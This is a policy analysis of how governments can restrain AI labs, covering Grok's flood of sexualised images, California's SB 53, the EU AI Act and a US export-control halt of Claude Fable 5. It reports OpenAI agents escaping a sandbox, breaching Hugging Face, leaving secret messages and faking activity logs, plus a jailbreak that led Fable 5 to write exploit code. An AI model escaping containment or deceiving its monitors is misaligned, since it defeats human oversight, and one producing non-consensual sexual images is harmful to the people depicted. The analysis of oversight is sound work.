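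The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is roughly 190 sexualised images a minute, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children* (2026). The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. Its estimate for children is based on roughly 100 pictures, so sampling error alone could change it by about a fifth. The New York Times counted only images of women over nine days and put the total at 1.8 million or more.

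Nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the study were still publicly accessible a week or more after researchers found them.

It is unclear who approved the December release, but nobody at xAI could have overruled Musk. He had joined in the trend by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replying "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt. Few staff were in a position to object, since Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

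### What xAI changed, and what came before each change

In the first days of January, X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. India's government had already demanded changes, and French ministers had gone to prosecutors. X blamed users, and its warning did not involve any change to Grok.

On 9 January X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, so those bans cannot have caused the limit, although Jefferson Public Radio described it as a response to them and to investigations elsewhere. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is a likelier influence, because it had contacted X on 5 January and given it until the 9th to explain itself. On 8 January the European Commission had also ordered X to keep its internal documents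 about Grok. But xAI also had a commercial reason to charge for a popular feature. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the limit "simply made that generation profitable", as HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* reported. People who did not pay could still make images in the separate Grok app.

On 14 January X announced much stricter limits. It said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. In the five days since the previous limit, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, and US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation on 14 January.

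This is the best evidence that outsiders changed a release decision at a founder-controlled lab, but so much happened in those five days that nobody can say which event mattered most. The company credits none of them, and in November a spokesperson said it had "acted promptly" after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. Bad publicity may also have mattered, since SpaceX was about to buy xAI and then go public.

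Later changes are easier to trace to Ofcom. xAI now stops people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images with the standalone Grok service, and no longer allows its companion chatbots to hold sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom attributes both steps to its "engagement" with the company. Ofcom has a reason to claim credit, but the limited scope of the changes suggests that its pressure mattered, because a company acting on its own principles would have had little reason to apply them only in the UK.

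None of these steps removed the tool. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said the subjects had not consented, and in April, NBC News found it still doing so in public, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026).

### Where the investigations stand

The authorities relied on laws that mostly predate the image tool. Where the last column gives "none known", no outcome appears to be public.

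| Authority | Law | Action in 2026 | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National rules on online content | Blocked Grok in January | All three lifted their blocks by 1 February |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Undecided in October |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | Opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February | None known |
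| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Undecided |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | EU data protection law | Opened an inquiry into X on 17 February | None known |
| California's attorney general | State laws on intimate images and child abuse material | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded on 16 January that xAI stop | None known |
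| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February and summoned Musk for April | Musk did not attend |
| Oregon and Virginia | Consumer protection law | Sued on 23 November | Cases have just begun |

The blocks in the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia worked fastest. The Philippines restored access to Grok within about a week, after xAI promised changes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia let Grok return on conditions.

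Ofcom opened its case quickly but has been slow to reach a decision. By October it had finished gathering evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, took reports from users and moderated the reported content. If it finds grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before it rules. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X, and X fixed this before any ruling.

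The Commission's case depends partly on what X did before it offered the image tool. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission accepts a narrower view, a founder could keep a risky product out of the assessment by putting it in a separate service.

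The Commission has not fined X over the images. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that the Commission had fined only two companies under the act by December. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the surge. That fine is less than SpaceX receives from Anthropic in two days of full rent. Vergnolle also says the US administration is pressing European regulators hard to enforce the act less.

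In the United States, 35 attorneys general called on the company in January to stop Grok from making such images. Oregon and Virginia sued ten months later. They allege that Musk's companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and they want civil penalties and court orders against further violations, according to IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Baltimore has brought a similar case under a city ordinance, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. Authorities in Canada and Brazil were also investigating in April.

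### What gave the authorities a hold

Regulators could start from conduct that was already illegal. Sexual images of children are a crime almost everywhere, and many countries and US states also forbid sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. Data protection regulators also had grounds to act, because a doctored photo of an identifiable person uses that person's data. Oregon and Virginia had to show only that the company had misled people about the tool or treated them unfairly, not that the tool itself was unlawful.

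Ofcom's influence depended as much on X being a large social network as on the images themselves. Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. It had only practical leverage over the standalone service, but xAI restricted that in January too, so Ofcom won changes to both products. It would have had much less influence over a lab without a social network.

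The victims and the evidence were also easy to see. Grok posted its images publicly, so researchers could count them, and any journalist could test a new restriction by typing a request. Regulators did not have to rely on a whistleblower or on Musk's word. When he said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, outsiders could challenge the claim with their own evidence.

Losing a market can hurt even a founder whom nobody can dismiss. SpaceX warned investors in its draft prospectus that the investigations could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", The Jerusalem Post reported. Musk had already given way to this kind of pressure in Brazil, which blocked X in 2024 after the company refused to comply with a judge's order. X eventually complied. Indonesia and Malaysia are less valuable to Musk than the United States, where nobody blocked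 Grok, so their bans may have worked mainly as a warning that countries with larger markets could block it too.

Apple and Google could have cut Grok off from new phone users almost everywhere at once. Both had removed Parler from their app stores in January 2021. Neither is publicly known to have removed X or Grok in 2026, although a private warning from either company could have influenced xAI. Apple had a reason for caution, because Musk's companies were suing it at the time over how it treated Grok in its store, and a removal could have looked like retaliation.

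An EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces the ban to the outrage over Grok. The day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. App stores have less influence over a product that people can open in a browser. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites offering such tools were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

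### What would be missing before a catastrophe

Suppose an xAI model learned during training to help people make a biological weapon. It would have no victims yet. Nobody outside the company, including journalists, could test it or see its harmful outputs, whereas outsiders could count Grok's three million sexualised images. A regulator would find out about the danger only if xAI or one of its staff reported it.

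The regulator would also need a law that the company was breaking. The laws behind the January cases mostly apply to illegal content, or to promises made to customers, and a training run involves neither. Some do impose duties before a launch, such as EU data protection law, which requires a company to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. In October Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had failed to assess the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it. But these laws generally let the company write its own assessment and go ahead without anyone's approval, and Ofcom began the Meta case only after the feature was available.

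Data protection has come closest to affecting the training itself. In a matter separate from the image inquiry, Ireland's regulator temporarily stopped X from using third parties' data to train Grok, according to Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. A regulator can therefore take away one of the inputs to a founder's training run. But data protection law does not let the regulator judge the danger, and xAI could continue training on data it may lawfully use and produce a model that is just as harmful.

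National blocks and app-store removals would not affect a model that only xAI's staff used. Indonesia can block its citizens from using Grok, but it has no power over xAI's data centre in Memphis. Only American authorities could order that site to stop. A foreign government could at most threaten the company's sales of other products.

The January restrictions also cost xAI little, because it limited one feature of one product and kept selling the rest. A founder asked to abandon a model that had cost billions of dollars would have a much stronger reason to resist, and might have time to do so. Ofcom had not reached a decision nine months after it opened its case, while a large training run can take about four months. xAI could still prevent some of the later harm by restricting Grok's image tool after the damage began, but restricting a dangerous model two weeks after a lab had published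 its weights would do little.

A California lawsuit may show whether older laws can apply to dangers that have not yet caused much harm. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 17 November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The old law of public nuisance lets a government ask a court to end a condition that endangers the community, in principle before a disaster happens. The state still has to prove the danger. OpenAI had published a detailed report on how its models broke into Hugging Face, but the state would have much less evidence against a lab whose founder chose to disclose nothing.

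## California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act: what the law lets regulators stop

California sued OpenAI under laws that predate AI, but it also has a law written for the most capable models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large labs to publish safety rules, follow them and report some accidents, but it doesn't let any official forbid a training run or a release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting a regulator order a model off the European market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that disobey such an order.

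### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is about 2.6 times the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta reported using for Llama 3.1 405B. The 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 could in theory reach the threshold in about 15 days.

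A lab is covered as soon as it begins a run it intends to take past the threshold, but it does not have to tell anyone that the run has begun.

Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A founder who also controls a business with large sales therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting the lab in a separate company with no sales.

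### What a covered lab must do

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

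The framework must explain how the lab sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages risks from internal use. It must also describe how the lab reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow the rules. But the lab does not have to name the person who decides, or give anyone the power to overrule that person. A founder could probably comply by writing that the chief executive reviews the test results and makes the decision.

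The founder can also rewrite the framework. After a material change, the lab has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A founder could loosen a limit, start a run the next day, and explain the change after the run finished.

When a lab releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The report may come out at the same time as the model, so people outside the lab aren't guaranteed any time to object before the release.

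A lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. At Colossus 1's theoretical speed, a lab could train an entire model of the threshold size in those 15 days.

The most unusual duty requires a large developer to send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office receives the summaries through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

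The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports under California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly account of incidents, but it may include only anonymised and combined information, so a shareholder could not learn from it which lab had lost control of a model. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

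### The penalties, and why they are not a veto

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required document, misleads the public about its compliance, hides an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Amendments in September 2025 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an Assembly analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025).

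SB 53 does not let the state license a training run, inspect a model or delay a release. An official who read an alarming summary would have to either persuade the lab to stop or find another law to use.

The duty to comply with the framework might still give regulators a way to block a release. If a lab has promised not to release a model above a certain danger threshold without a particular safeguard, releasing it anyway breaks the law. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court prohibit unlawful business practices, and SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so the attorney general could ask a judge to block the release. Nobody appears to have tried this. Even if it worked, the judge would be enforcing a promise that the founder wrote and could change.

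### Three labs under the same law

xAI is part of SpaceX, and its largest models are almost certainly above the compute threshold. SpaceX's revenue makes it a large developer. The affiliate rule would have had the same effect before the merger, because Musk controlled both companies.

The penalties would hardly affect SpaceX. At full delivery, Anthropic is due to pay it about $3.1 billion a month in rent, so a hundred maximum penalties would equal about one day's rent. A public finding that SpaceX had broken the law might hurt it more, because shareholders could use the finding in a suit that requires them to prove a knowing violation of law.

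A lab with large investments but little revenue has far fewer duties under SB 53. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above the threshold, it would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a framework, and it would not have to publish a release report unless it released the model. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine even if such a lab hides an incident.

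SB 53 imposes no duties on a lab that stays below the threshold, so a company that trained a model with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would not have to disclose its plans, tests or accidents. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions, but the legislature would have to change them.

| Duty under SB 53 | xAI, inside SpaceX | Little revenue, above the compute threshold | Below the compute threshold |
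|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a report at release | Yes, with risk assessments | Basic facts only | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes | Only under general law |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 | None |

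### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was the first major test of the incident rules. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Three of them require death, physical injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, so the breach does not fit them. Under those three parts, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone gets hurt.

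The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is questionable because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception of the developer. Mission Local reported that an outside investigation later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That report came out after Snow spoke, so he may have judged the incident on weaker evidence.

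In any case, the state would have had to rely on OpenAI to decide that the incident met the law's definition and to describe it honestly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI and served it with a subpoena in September. He could also subpoena a founder-controlled lab. His office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

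California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unlike SB 53, those laws let a judge order a company to change how it works. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it objects to, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

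One allegation in the suit concerns whether staff can stop a run in practice. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI's limit for dismissing such an alert was 30 minutes.

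The state has not yet proved any of this. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. The case will probably take much longer than a training run.

### Who may warn the state

SB 53 also encourages staff to report risks. A lab may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The lab also may not use a contract to prevent such a report, which limits the confidentiality agreements that have kept some departing staff quiet. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

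If the lab retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses, which could help an employee accuse a founder without the founder reading the complaint. But the other directors would know about a danger they could not stop with their votes, so the employee would do better to contact the attorney general as well.

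SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified, although he knew how the models were made. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly analysis records that they removed contractors.

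Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. That law is little help to an engineer who believes a run is dangerous but can't point to a rule the lab has broken. SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to the press.

### What the European Commission can order

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would exceed it. Coverage does not depend on a lab's revenue.

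Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and its powers increase in steps.

1. **Notice.** A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Labs plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission could learn of a large run before it ends.
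2. **Information.** The Commission can demand the technical documents that the lab has to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance.
3. **Evaluation.** If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.
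4. **Mitigation.** If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the lab to reduce the risk. It may talk to the lab first, and can make any promises the lab offers legally binding.
5. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can require the lab to limit the model's availability, take it off the European market or recall it.

The legislation calls the last two "requests", but the Commission can fine a lab that ignores them. It can also fine a lab for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the lab can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice.

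Anthropic's rent alone would bring SpaceX about $37 billion a year at the full rate. An EU fine of 3 per cent of that would be $1.1 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. But Musk could still decide that a valuable model was worth the fine. A lab with almost no turnover would risk an EU fine of only €15 million, well under 1 per cent of what Safe Superintelligence had raised.

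The AI Act therefore comes much closer to a formal veto than SB 53 does, but only over release. A founder can avoid an order to withdraw a model from Europe by never offering it there. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. If SpaceX's staff used an unreleased Grok model in Memphis, the Commission would have little basis for stopping them.

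The Hugging Face breach shows how awkward this boundary is. According to KQED, OpenAI had used both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The Commission could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI offered it in Europe, but the unreleased model would be harder to reach. A recall also could not retrieve copies of published weights.

In 2025 the Commission endorsed a voluntary code of practice as its preferred way for developers of general-purpose models to show compliance with the AI Act. Among founder-controlled labs, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both are still bound by the Act, but a lab that hasn't signed the code has to convince the AI Office by other means that it complies.

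The Commission does not appear to have announced a forced evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers by early December 2026. It may have sent requests for information without publicising them. It had held the powers for only four months, and its inquiry into Grok's images under a different law was still open after ten months, so a quick decision about a model would be surprising. Enforcement could also begin unevenly, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

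### New York, Illinois and the bill California rejected

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives labs 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the final law does not include the ban.

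Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could find that a founder had ignored the lab's own framework, whereas California mostly has to learn this from the lab. Somebody else would still have to act on the finding, and the auditor, like the evaluator in an investors' safety clause, would need protection from dismissal by the founder.

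California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and required developers to set up safety governance before training began. It would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut down a model promptly, even during training.

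People often called this a kill switch, but the developer would have controlled it, so a founder who thought a model was safe could have chosen not to use it. Another provision came closer to a veto. It would have banned developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this ban. Of the four decisions, it would have covered release and much of internal deployment, but not starting or continuing a training run.

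After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to develop an alternative, which led to SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is probably right about the reporting duty, since the bill defined incidents more broadly. The bill's ban is less likely to have applied, because the models escaped during an evaluation.

### Whether disclosure should come first

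The case for SB 53's disclosure approach is that legislators know too little to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Labs design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check the labs' claims.

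The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, since AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A ban based on today's tests might block harmless models and miss dangerous ones. SB 53's supporters see it as a foundation for later laws, and it has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois.

Critics answer that disclosure does little for the public if labs decide what to disclose. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have allowed California to start setting up mandatory audits sooner. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the breach, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A founder could impose the same limits or refuse to allow any outside investigation.

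Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's call for more oversight is notable because one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

OpenAI moved towards the critics after the breach. It had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen security rules and require labs to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An expert quoted in the article suggested that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards. Even if that is true, the rule could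 still be a good one.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a warning would come before irreversible harm. Disclosure can help legislators write better rules in time if dangerous models cause several small accidents first, and the Hugging Face breach is some evidence for this. But a law that only collects evidence will have been inadequate if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Founder control strengthens the critics' case, because no board could act on a published warning over the founder's objection.

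A reasonable next step would be to keep the disclosure rules and give regulators a narrow power to pause. For example, if a lab reported that a model had evaded its controls, or an auditor found that the lab had broken its framework, a regulator could order a 30-day pause while independent experts investigated. The regulator would not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. A false alarm would delay the lab by a month, which is a real but bearable setback.

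### Attempts to override the states

Labs and their allies in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2025). Congress left the ban out of that bill too.

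In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, had already asked whether it could override those laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed that idea in a letter (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to override one. None appears to have overridden SB 53 by early December 2026.

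A lab can also go to court itself. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires companies to reveal what data they train on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, because it lets labs remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify what they removed.

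SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and the federal government. Musk's SpaceX is a major federal contractor, so an agency could write contract terms that exempt some of the company's AI work from California's rules. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own new rules on how labs manage catastrophic risk, so they could not fill any gap.

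A federal law could give a regulator the power that California lacks. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and told Mission Local he did not regret it, wants a federal AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the Hugging Face breach. Its rules would cover training decisions inside the lab, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's power to recall a model can stop. The federal government can already halt a release without such a law, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5.

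## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5: a government halting a release

The United States has no law requiring a licence to release an AI model, but the Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology. On 12 June 2026 the department used that power against Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone in under five hours. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led a lab to suspend general access to a model. Anthropic's founders do not clearly control the company, but the order would have bound a founder-controlled lab too, because it applied regardless of who held the votes.

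### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

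On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, but it also develops competing models, so its motives are unclear. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

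On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the public model. At 1 pm they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain, according to an Anthropic source. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

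Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious. It later gave the same tasks to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker systems could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the researchers had found.

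But Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that reviewers at the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, had raised the same concern as Amazon. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew something that Anthropic's tests missed.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

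The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often used such letters to stop American chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Such a letter takes effect at once, without a public rule or a hearing.

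The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export. When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat this as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in London. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too.

Anthropic could comply with the order that evening only by shutting out everyone, because it had hundreds of millions of users and could not reliably check their nationality in real time. Business customers had also built the models into their own software, so a request might come from an automated tool shared by staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned those customers that they might need to find and block such connections themselves.

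Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. Officials tried that morning to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, which supports that reading.

The general halt therefore depended on Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality. The company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq (2026). A lab that could identify its foreign users would have to cut off only them. It would lose a lot of income, but Americans could keep using a model that their government considered dangerous.

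### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities support a finding of risk, but calls it unprecedented to use those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

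It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over such access, which suggests they think it lacks this power now.

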